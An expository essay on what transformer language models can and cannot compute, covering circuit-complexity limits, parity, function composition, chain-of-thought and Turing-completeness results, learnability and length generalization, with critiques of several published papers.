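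Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that transformers are this limited because their computation is so parallel. A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, which makes training on huge corpora practical, and TC0 is roughly the class of tasks that enough processors can finish in a constant number of parallel steps. They speculate that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

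### Five cups and an unproved conjecture

That a transformer with logarithmic precision stays within TC0 is a theorem. To conclude that it cannot do some particular task, one also has to show that the task lies outside TC0, and this is where the proofs usually run out. The standard classes are nested like this:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

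L contains the tasks that a computer can do with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input length, and P contains those it can do in time that grows as some power of that length. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, but nobody has proved that L, or even P, is larger than TC0. Few theorists expect these classes to be equal, but if TC0 equaled P, every limit that depends on the difference between them would disappear.

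Suppose that five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and a text lists n swaps, such as cups 1 and 4, then cups 2 and 5. A person can find where the ball ends up by following it one swap at a time. A transformer with 80 layers cannot do that for 1,000 swaps, because it has only 80 sequential stages, but it might have another method. A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates (the class TC0) could track five cups through any number of swaps only if they could also do everything in a class called NC1, which allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of n but limits each gate to two inputs. Theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but this too is unproved. For reasons from group theory, fixed-depth circuits are enough for four cups or fewer.

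The gap in the proof is unlikely to close soon. Hahn notes that an unconditional proof that soft-attention transformers cannot always evaluate logical formulas would separate TC0 from NC1, a problem that has been open for decades. The condition differs for other tasks. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, if TC0 differs from P, a transformer cannot always decide in a single pass whether a given grammar generates a given sentence.

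### How far a deep model gets

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a model of fixed depth fails at some number of swaps. It does not specify that number, which matters in practice.

The answer may be surprisingly large, because swaps can be combined without knowing where the ball is. Swap 1 followed by swap 2 amounts to a single rearrangement of the cups, one of only 120 possible. Swaps 3 and 4 can be combined at the same time, as can every later pair. Each round halves the list, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement, which shows where the ball went. The number of rounds therefore grows with the logarithm of n.

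*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows in this way can recognize any regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can check in one reading. Parity needs two states, and tracking the ball needs five. A similar earlier result required different weights for each input length. The new construction repeats one block of layers, so the same weights work for every length. The proof still idealizes the transformer somewhat, for example by letting each head average over only its highest-scoring positions.

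From this they calculate that 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for strings of about 440,000. A related task is to tell whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, which resembles following a long chain of inferences. For this task, they calculate that 32 layers are enough for networks of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for networks of up to 2.1 billion.

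The string figures may be too generous. They fit a formula of four layers for each doubling of the length, plus five, but the general theorem in the same paper uses a repeated block of eight layers and nine final ones. If the block runs once for each doubling, 32 layers would cover only 4 symbols and 80 layers only 256. If each swap takes one token and the context window holds 256,000 tokens, the first formula implies that some 80-layer transformer could track the cups through any list that fits in the window, while under the second count the proof guarantees this only up to 256 swaps.

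Each count describes what one particular construction achieves, so neither is a limit, and a better construction might go further with the same number of layers. Nobody seems to have found the length at which a real model must fail. Extra width is a poor substitute for depth here. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, if the usual conjectures hold, the width of a fixed-depth model would have to grow faster than any power of n.

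### Whose mother is a doctor?

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies a task much closer to what people ask of chatbots. A prompt states who each person's mother is, then each mother's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model has to compose two functions. If g takes a person to their mother and f takes a mother to her profession, the answer is f(g(John)).

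Their theorem is about a transformer with a single layer. Let n be the number of entries in each list, H the number of attention heads, d the length of each head's output and p the number of bits per number. The layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

If the two sides differ by R, the transformer answers a random query about a random function wrongly with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n).

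The proof involves three imaginary people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows only that the question is about John. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen, but Faye doesn't know this, so her message has to cover the profession of every woman on her list. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so specifying one takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye's message is shorter than that, two different functions produce the same message, and for some mother Xavier cannot tell which of two professions is right. The same argument applies to a single attention layer. Each head takes from the list of professions a sum consisting of d numbers and one more number for normalization, for a total of H(d + 1)p bits.

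GPT-3 is a convenient test because OpenAI published its dimensions in 2020. Each layer has 96 heads with outputs of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and n log₂ n passes this when n is about 14,350. The prompt would therefore have to list about 14,350 mothers and 14,350 professions. Even at one token per entry, that is fourteen times GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The guaranteed minimum error rate is close to zero just past the threshold, reaches about 10% when n is 20,000, and never exceeds a third.

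So the theorem does not restrict even one layer of GPT-3 on any prompt it could receive. Newer models have context windows long enough for such a prompt, but they also have dozens of layers, and a second layer removes the bottleneck. In a one-layer model, the head has to collect information about professions before the model has identified John's mother as Helen. With two layers, the first can identify Helen and the second can look up her profession. A one-layer bound is good evidence that composition needs sequential stages, but almost no evidence about a model with 96 layers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not work for multiple layers, so their introduction overstates the result when it calls function composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture".

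A different argument applies to deeper models. A computer can work out a transformer's output with very little memory by recomputing intermediate values whenever it needs them instead of storing them. Therefore, no transformer can always tell whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal, unless L equals a class called NL that contains it. Whether the two classes are equal is also an open question.

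These results do not explain why language models do badly at multiplying long numbers, though some researchers believe they go a long way towards explaining failures on such tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) reports that GPT-4 in early 2023 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 4% with four-digit numbers. Multiplying two numbers amounts to adding up shifted copies of one of them, and circuits with majority gates can add many numbers at a fixed depth. Multiplication is therefore in TC0, and the results do not rule it out for a transformer, so GPT-4's errors must have had some other cause.

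### A bound for many layers, without a conjecture

Hahn's proof that a transformer must give wrong answers about parity relies on no unproven conjecture, but it assumes hard attention. Chen and colleagues allow soft attention, and describe their result as the first unconditional lower bound for decoder-only transformers with several layers, the design behind today's chatbots. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence, with each step using the result of the one before. The prompt lists the functions in reverse, so the function needed first comes last. This order matters because a token in these models cannot attend to tokens that come after it in the prompt, so the tokens that describe later steps cannot receive the results of earlier steps.

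A transformer with L layers cannot do this task if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. With L + 1 layers, a very small transformer can do it. The proof again treats the layers as rounds of messages between people who each know part of the input. After every round, it finds a large set of inputs that have all produced the same messages so far. If the set is still large enough after L rounds, it contains two inputs that need different answers, and the last person cannot tell them apart.

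The result shows how much difference a single layer can make, but no real model comes close to meeting its condition. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so even if the product Hdp were only 2, the prompt would need at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. For GPT-3 the product is 196,608, and each additional layer divides the exponent by 16.

Quanta Magazine concludes that some compositional problems will always be beyond language models built on transformers. That is correct if the model stays fixed while the problems grow without limit. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display has a similar limit. Binghui Peng, who helped prove both theorems on composition, says more carefully in the same article that a larger model can solve much harder problems, until the problems grow as well.

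### How to read a limit theorem

Four conditions decide what a theorem of this sort implies about an actual model:

| Result | Input lengths | What counts as failure | Precision | Conjecture needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn, hard attention | All beyond some unstated length | A wrong answer on some strings | Any | None |
| Hahn, soft attention | The limit as length grows | Loss close to that of a guess | Any | None |
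| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022 | All beyond some unstated length | A wrong answer on at least one input | Logarithmic | TC0 differs from a larger class |
| Peng and colleagues, one layer | Any that satisfy the inequality | A stated error rate on random functions | Part of the inequality | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Any that satisfy the inequality | A wrong answer on at least one input | Part of the inequality | None |

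A result that holds only beyond some unstated length cannot show that a given model will fail on a given question. Hahn notes this about his own work, since for any maximum length one can build a transformer that handles every shorter string perfectly, though it may need more heads, more layers or larger weights. An explicit inequality is more useful because anyone can put in the numbers and check whether it applies.

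"Cannot solve" also usually means "gets at least one input wrong", so such a theorem is consistent with a model that answers 999 questions in 1,000 correctly. That accuracy may be enough for an ordinary user, but an adversary could choose the questions the model gets wrong.

Some early papers proved that transformers can carry out any computation, while later ones limit them to AC0 or TC0. Both results are correct because they rest on different assumptions. The early proofs allowed numbers of unlimited precision and as many steps as the computation required.

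The limits depend just as much on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their result does not apply to a model that can condition on its own previous output, and a chatbot does this whenever its reply is longer than one token.

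## Do the proofs still hold when the model writes out its steps?

The limits proved for a single forward pass still hold for each pass, but they mostly don't apply to the whole answer when the model writes out its steps. The software appends each new token to the text, which feeds a result from the top layer back in at the bottom, where the next pass can build on it. An 80-layer model has 80 sequential stages if it must answer at once, but up to 80,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens first.

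### Parity, one bit at a time

To find the parity of 10110, the model can write, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even: odd, odd, even, odd, odd. The last word is the answer. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit. Hahn proved that a model with hard attention cannot compute parity in one pass, but it can with these written steps.

The same method works for tracking the ball under five cups. The model writes down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass has to apply only one swap. This works whether or not TC0 is as small as theorists believe. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that written steps greatly improved accuracy on combining permutations, which is what tracking the cups requires, and that models with few layers gained the most.

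Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, trained small transformers on the parity of strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded at all lengths when they wrote every running parity, or only every second or third one, but began to fail with sparser steps. Replacing the parities with a row of dots, which gives the model extra passes but nothing useful to read back, helped much less, even when there were far more dots than bits. So the written steps help mainly through their content, not through the extra computing time.

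A looped transformer can work through many steps without writing them out, by sending its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a model can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. Some safety arguments assume that long reasoning must appear in readable text, so a switch to this design could undermine them.

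### How much the number of steps matters

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. In these results, the precision of the transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length, as in the TC0 theorem.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Attention assumed |
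|---|---|---|
| Up to a multiple of log n | Only tasks in TC0, as with no steps | Softmax |
| Up to a multiple of n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Averaging over the highest-scoring positions |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the tasks in P | Averaging over the highest-scoring positions |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Softmax |

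A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are few possible chains of that length. If the model writes ten bits about an input of 1,024 symbols, only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit of fixed depth can test them all in parallel, keep the one in which every bit is what the model would have written, and read off the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, had proved only that such models stay within the possibly larger class L, and they knew of no concrete problem on which logarithmically many steps would help.

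The results for longer chains come from having the model imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a head that moves along an unlimited tape of cells. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in the current cell and uses a fixed table to determine what to write there, which way to move the head, and which of a few internal states to enter.

A transformer has no tape, so it keeps a log instead. Each token records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the move. Suppose that the head starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. To take the next step, the transformer

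1. adds up the moves, which puts the head at cell 1;
2. finds the most recent step at which the head was at cell 1;
3. reads the symbol written at that step, which is B, and applies the table.

A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing about t tokens, so with polynomially many tokens it can solve any task that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time (the class P). It cannot solve anything outside P this way, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer for that many tokens in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Their construction needs a slightly non-standard form of normalization and attention.

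### The fewest steps that will do

Since steps cost time and money, people would like to know how short a chain of thought can be. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that some tasks need long ones. For any reasonable budget r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}\big(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\big)$$

where CoT(r(n)) is the class of tasks that some transformer solves with at most a multiple of r(n) written steps. Some task is therefore solvable with n^1.01 steps but not with any multiple of n. The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, according to which computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. The theorem guarantees that such tasks exist, but doesn't tell anyone whether a particular task is among them.

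Amiri and colleagues proved lower bounds on the number of written steps that particular tasks require, assuming hard attention. For parity, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. Their proof extends Hahn's method, which fixes some input bits so that every internal vector depends on only a few of the remaining bits. They then go through the written tokens in order and fix the few bits that each one depends on, which determines the whole chain and therefore the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the string, many bits are still free at the end. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some strings.

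They also show that multiplying two N-digit binary numbers takes at least on the order of N steps, and that a fast method based on the Fourier transform can do it in about N log N. The method taught in school takes about N². For 1,000-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors, the fast method takes roughly 10,000 steps and the school method takes a million.

These bounds concern the hardest inputs, and it is not known whether a model with soft attention could learn in training to solve the same problems with shorter chains. Amiri and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, two reasoning models of the time, on parity, multiplication and median problems. When the models answered correctly, the length of their chains of thought grew at least in proportion to the input's length. This fits the theory, but there may be a shorter method that the models did not find.

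### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue for a much stronger limit, which they believe holds for reasoning models too:

1. Given a prompt of N tokens, a language model performs about N²d operations, where d is the length of its internal vectors.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
3. So a language model cannot do those tasks correctly, and neither can an agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often with other software).

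Line 1 is roughly right about the cost of a single token. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model and found that it performed the same 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, however hard the question. (The formula leaves out another term, N times d², which is the larger one for short prompts, but this doesn't affect the argument much.)

Line 2 is also true, by the time hierarchy theorem, but some of their examples don't support it. They say that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations and so can exceed the limit. But two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least 20,000 tokens. N² is then at least 400 million, before multiplying by d, while the ordinary method needs only a million multiplications. Their theorem also covers every task of cubic complexity in some n smaller than N. With n = 10 and N = 100, such a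 task might take 1,000 operations, well within the limit.

The main error is in the step to line 3, which applies line 1's limit for a single token to the whole answer. A model that writes T tokens performs at least T times N²d operations. If the reply is as long as the prompt, T equals N and the total is at least N³d.

Another of their examples has the same problem. They argue that a model cannot list every string of k tokens from a given set, because the number of strings grows exponentially. With two tokens and k = 3 there are eight strings, and a model that writes them out gets at least one forward pass for each. They add that the model cannot say how many strings there are, but this only requires computing 2ᵏ, which is much easier than listing them.

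Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape these limits. One is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step of the task may need more computation than that operation can do. But an algorithm breaks a large task into small steps. When a model imitates a Turing machine, no step is harder than looking up one symbol and one entry in a table.

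Their other reason is that models may write far fewer tokens than many tasks need. This is a much better point, but how much it rules out depends on how many tokens the model can write and how many the task needs. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, trained a 12-layer transformer to solve Sudokus by systematic search. The model periodically summarized where the search stood and continued from the summary alone. The training puzzles took at most 4,096 tokens to solve, but the model solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each took between one and nine million tokens. The task was narrow and the training data spelled out the search procedure, but the small amount of computation per token clearly didn't limit the total computation.

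That result is also hard to reconcile with the general ceiling on "reasoning depth" that Guo (2026) claims to calculate from a model's layers and width alone. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo reports ceilings between 19 and 31 for twelve architectures and says that no amount of training can raise them. If "reasoning depth" means the number of written steps, the Sudoku solver went far beyond these ceilings.

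The argument is weaker still for agents, because an agent can write a program and run it. Sikka and Sikka's example is checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and they stipulate that the checker may not use bounds, heuristics or other approximations. The example therefore shows only that comparing every route takes too long. A standard exact algorithm settles the question in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do quickly. They also accept that several language models working together can do more than one. This weakens their case, because calling one model a hundred times amounts to the same computation as calling a hundred copies once each.

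Part of the argument still holds when the model writes out its steps. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 20 disks that is 1,048,575 moves, too many to write out in a context window of a million tokens, and with 100 disks no computer could list them. A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens also cannot solve anything outside P. But these limits apply to ordinary computers as well, so they are not specific to transformers. Reaching such a limit also doesn't force a model to hallucinate, since it could output a statement that the task is too long.

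### "Turing-complete, so it can do anything"

Transformers with unlimited written steps are Turing-complete, which means they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. It is also a mistake to conclude from this that a language model can do anything a computer can.

Turing completeness is less impressive than it sounds, since de Wynter proved a similar result for an idealized version of Age of Empires II. By the theorem for transformers, a transformer can imitate any given Turing machine if it has the right weights. Some Turing machines can run any program they receive as input, so a single set of weights could in principle run whatever program the prompt contains, but someone would still have to find those weights and write the program.

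The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real model has a finite context window, and once the written steps fill it, the model has to discard text, summarize it, or store it elsewhere. Numerical precision is less of a problem than it once seemed. Brösamle and Eckstein show how a transformer with softmax attention and heavily rounded numbers can simulate a Turing machine if its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

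A model given "enough time" may need an enormous number of steps. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) gave the first proof of Turing completeness for softmax attention, which real models use. They found it hard to make softmax locate a Turing machine's head on its tape, so they imitated a counter machine, which has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. A transformer can work out the counters' values by counting tokens.

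This method works well for parity. The model repeatedly subtracts two from the number of ones, writing a mark each time. For 10110, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, skipping zero, so the number of ones is odd.

Most tasks also depend on the order of the symbols, which counts don't record. Jiang and colleagues prove that their basic construction cannot even recognize palindromes. They solve this by giving the model information about the relative positions of tokens. For each letter of the alphabet, the model then adds filler tokens until the length of the whole text, written in binary, encodes where that letter occurs in the input. Before the actual computation begins, the text has to be more than two million tokens long for an input of 20 letters, and more than two trillion for 40. The proof shows that softmax is no barrier in principle, but the method is impractical.

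Finally, the theorem doesn't show what a transformer can learn through training. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that even their more realistic constructions don't generally show that a transformer can learn a task. They point out that it is hard to train transformers to imitate simple machines with a fixed number of memory states, even though suitable weights exist.

### Multiplication with and without written steps

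Multiplication is a good test because GPT-4 did badly at it, although the known limits on a single pass don't rule out multiplication. Merrill and Sabharwal cite 2023 work by Dziri and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's reasoning got worse as problems required longer chains of intermediate results, each depending on earlier ones. This finding documented one model's failures but could not show whether the design, the training or the lack of written steps caused them.

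Amiri and colleagues tested the role of written steps by training small transformers, with two or three layers, to multiply binary numbers. Models that had to output the product immediately did not generalize. They could get the digits at both ends right and still fail in the middle. Models that first wrote out the steps of a fast multiplication method based on the Fourier transform got at least 99.8% of new products right at every length from 8 to 16 digits.

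The middle digits of a product are hard because they depend on much of the input. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digit of the product depends only on their last digits, while the fourth digit from the right depends on four pairs of digits and on whatever is carried from the columns to its right. Researchers measure this dependence by a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs. Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, and the middle digits of a product also score high, but no digit of a sum does.

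Amiri and colleagues connect this with a 2024 analysis by Hahn and Rofin. A transformer can compute a highly sensitive function in one pass only if its weights are so finely balanced that small changes ruin the result, and ordinary training rarely produces such weights for long inputs. Written steps help because each one depends on only a few tokens. On this account, GPT-4's errors are better evidence about the results of training than about the limits of the architecture.

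Writing out steps is not always enough, however. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers to recognize correct binary products of up to 100 symbols, using steps modelled on a counter machine. With information about relative positions, the models scored 100%, even on inputs of up to 300 symbols. Without it, they scored 64.4% on inputs of up to 100 symbols and almost zero on longer ones.

Performance also depends on the procedure a model has learned to write out. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 multiplied using the school method, and its performance dropped sharply at ten digits or more. Newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol do better, with no errors on the products in Mohsenvand's tests.

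After learning from written steps, a model may also be able to skip some of them. Deng, Choi and Shieber proposed in 2024 to fine-tune a model to reason in fewer and fewer written steps, so that it gradually learns to do the work internally. Amiri and colleagues expect the architecture to limit this, because the number of steps has to grow with the number of digits. But their bound assumes hard attention and describes only how fast the number of steps must grow, so it doesn't rule out success at any particular number of digits.

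## Does training find what the architecture allows?

A task can be expressible without being learnable. Parity is the best-studied case in which a solution exists and training usually misses it.

### A parity solution that training misses

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, worked out by hand the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes parity for strings of any length. If the string has length n and contains k ones, the network works as follows:

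1. In the first layer, an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the string, which gives the fraction of ones, k/n.
2. The feedforward network at each position i compares i with k and marks the position where they are equal. For 10110, k is 3, so it marks position 3.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

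This network made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence was low. Its final score shrinks with the square of the string's length, so at about 1,000 bits it gives the right answer a probability of at most 50.00005%. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can restore full confidence, but only without the small constant that programmers add to prevent division by zero. Chiang and Cholak knew of no implementation that leaves the constant out.

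They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position information. None learned parity under any of the many settings they tried. To see why, they took the hand-built network and varied the single weight that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. Near that value, the loss rises and falls so rapidly that if the weight is even slightly off, the optimizer has no useful direction to follow.

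A transformer can fail to learn a task because of a design detail that takes one line of code to change. Transformers easily learned to tell whether a string starts with 1, but those trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings. An attention head can learn to favour the first position strongly enough for short strings, but in a long string the many other positions together outweigh it. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length fixed this completely. The same change improved English-to-Vietnamese translation of long sentences by a model trained only on short ones, from 11.4 to 12.4 on a standard quality score.

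### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the failure on parity by its average sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} \#\{\, i : \text{flipping bit } i \text{ of } x \text{ changes } f(x) \,\}$$

For strings of 100 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority, which is whether more than half of the bits are ones, has an average sensitivity of about 8, because flipping one bit can change the answer only when the count is nearly tied. The function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

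A single bit moves an evenly spread attention average by only 1/n. To react to every bit of a long string, the network has to magnify tiny differences, and it can do this through layer normalization, by dividing by a number close to zero. But a slight change in the weights then changes that divisor a great deal. Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem. Suppose that a transformer T with weights θ always outputs +1 or −1, and nudge its weights by a vector Δ of length ρ in a random direction. Then

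$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

where L is the number of layers and d the width of the network. The last term is tiny in a wide network. For parity, as_n/n is 1, so however small the nudge, long enough strings will expose an average squared error of about 1. A network that always output 0, halfway between the two answers, would do as well. For majority, as_n/n goes to zero, and the theorem says nothing against it.

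The weights that solve parity are therefore isolated points in weight space, surrounded by weights that perform badly. This also explains why a model that has learned parity on short strings fails on longer ones, since a deviation from the exact weights that is too slight to matter on short strings causes errors as the strings get longer. A model can avoid this problem by writing out the running parity.

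Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much random nudges changed the output. The effect grew steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for majority or the first bit. Training could still find parity solutions, however. At 25 bits, 39 runs converged, and the loss fell suddenly just as the network became fragile. The theorem concerns the landscape of solutions in the limit of very long strings, and doesn't describe how an optimizer moves among them. It also assumes that every position can attend to the whole string, which is not true of the models behind chatbots.

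Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count a function's strings of zero sensitivity, those on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has none, while for majority almost all N-bit strings qualify when N is large. They prove that, in a version of the transformer without the small constant in layer normalization, random weights almost surely compute a function with many such strings once N is large enough. The weights that compute parity at every length therefore occupy zero volume in weight space, so a random starting point has zero probability of being one of them.

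Kövér and colleagues conclude that such functions are provably unlearnable, but this claim is weaker than it sounds. The best-fitting line through a set of data points also has zero volume in the space of possible lines, and gradient descent finds it easily. Parity is different because, as Hahn and Rofin point out, parameters that are slightly off don't compute it even approximately. Kövér and colleagues' criterion also rules out the first-bit task, which transformers learn well at the lengths they train on. The result applies only to sufficiently long strings, and these may be very long. For a network of width 4,096 with 32 layers, their formula requires about N⁵⁹ zero-sensitivity strings of length N, which is more than the total number of strings of that length until N passes 500.

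These results describe an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Hahn and Rofin also observed this bias by generating random functions of 10 bits, training transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and examining the models' outputs on the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. A transformer with too little data to determine the answer therefore tends to guess a less sensitive function, which helps if the true pattern depends on few inputs at a time and hurts otherwise.

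### From short training inputs to long ones

A model trained to add numbers of up to 12 digits may or may not be able to add 20-digit numbers. Success on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalization. The leading account of when it happens uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers.

In a C-RASP program, each position in the text keeps some true-or-false values and some whole numbers. A position can get information from other positions only by counting how many positions, up to and including itself, have a given property. This is enough to check whether a string of round brackets balances. Each position counts the opening and closing brackets so far and marks itself if there are more closing ones. The string balances if no position has a mark and the two final counts are equal. The program works at every length because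 no number in it depends on the length. No C-RASP program can compute parity or check whether brackets of two types balance.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for tasks with such a program, a certain kind of learner is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this learner as choosing, from a restricted class of transformers, one that fits the training data perfectly, with a penalty that favours simpler models. As the training inputs grow longer, the chosen transformers settle on a single algorithm, which from then on is correct for longer inputs too. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), a related guarantee holds without position information if the program never refers to positions. Otherwise, it requires a separate encoding of each absolute position.

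An actual optimizer does not search for the simplest perfect fit, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) nevertheless reports that the tasks expressible in C-RASP very closely match those on which trained transformers generalize to longer inputs. C-RASP covers only part of the circuit class TC0, so if this match holds, transformers learn to generalize to longer inputs on far fewer tasks than they can express.

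Written steps make transformers Turing-complete, but Kraus and colleagues proved in 2026 that they mostly don't remove this limit for learning. In Wei's statement of the theorem (*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, 2026), a task is already in TC0 if a C-RASP program with position information can produce its chain of thought. Length generalization therefore fails at infinitely many lengths for any task outside TC0. If TC0 is as small as theorists believe, one such task is tracking a ball under five cups as the cups are swapped. Suitable weights could do this with written steps, but the idealized learner would not extend the method from short lists of swaps to all longer ones.

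The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position, and both assumptions matter. For example, Jiang and colleagues needed relative positions to recognize palindromes. Without relative positions, a simple machine can do anything that C-RASP with written steps can do on inputs up to length n, using a number of memory states that grows only as a power of n. Such a machine would need exponentially many states to check palindromes. The limit therefore seems to come more from particular ways of encoding position than from transformers in general.

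Wei applies the theorem to language. Sentences such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false" can nest to any depth, and evaluating all of them is outside TC0 if the usual conjecture holds. Wei concludes that transformers cannot learn structural generalization, defined as applying a finite set of rules correctly at every depth. Wei uses this to explain why transformers scored 40.6% on a test of unfamiliar sentence structures, while systems with built-in linguistic rules scored 70.8%.

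The conclusion about every depth follows from the premises, but the explanation of the scores doesn't. That test stops at a depth of 12, and many transformers have enough sequential stages (about 12) to evaluate a structure that deep from the bottom up. By Wei's definition, people would also lack structural generalization in practice, since they struggle with three levels of nesting in the middle of a sentence. Wei answers that linguists want to measure competence, not human performance. That is a reasonable aim, but then failures at depth 12 need another explanation. Difficulty in learning is the obvious candidate.

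### Seven theories against trained models

There are so many theories that one can find support for predicting that a model can, or cannot, do almost any task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, therefore used seven theories to classify the same 19 tasks as easy or hard, proved the missing predictions themselves, and compared all the predictions with what trained models did. The table shows how many of each theory's predictions were correct.

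| Theory | How it pictures a transformer | Same length (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head copies from one earlier position; the model can track order but cannot count in cycles | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Fixed-depth circuit without majority gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Fixed-depth circuit with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Program that counts earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
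| MPC | Many machines that exchange limited messages in rounds and compute freely in between | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Reader who gets a short summary of the earlier text and a few tokens from it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Learner that fails if average sensitivity grows in proportion to length | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

The tasks included parity and majority, looking up a symbol at a given position, binary addition, balancing brackets, and finding connections in a network. For "same length", Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on inputs of each size from 8 to 256, using between 256 and 65,536 examples. For "longer inputs", they trained on inputs of size up to 32 and tested on inputs of size up to 256, trying three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position. They also tested five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5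 Flash) on the tasks, with reasoning switched off and inputs of size up to 128.

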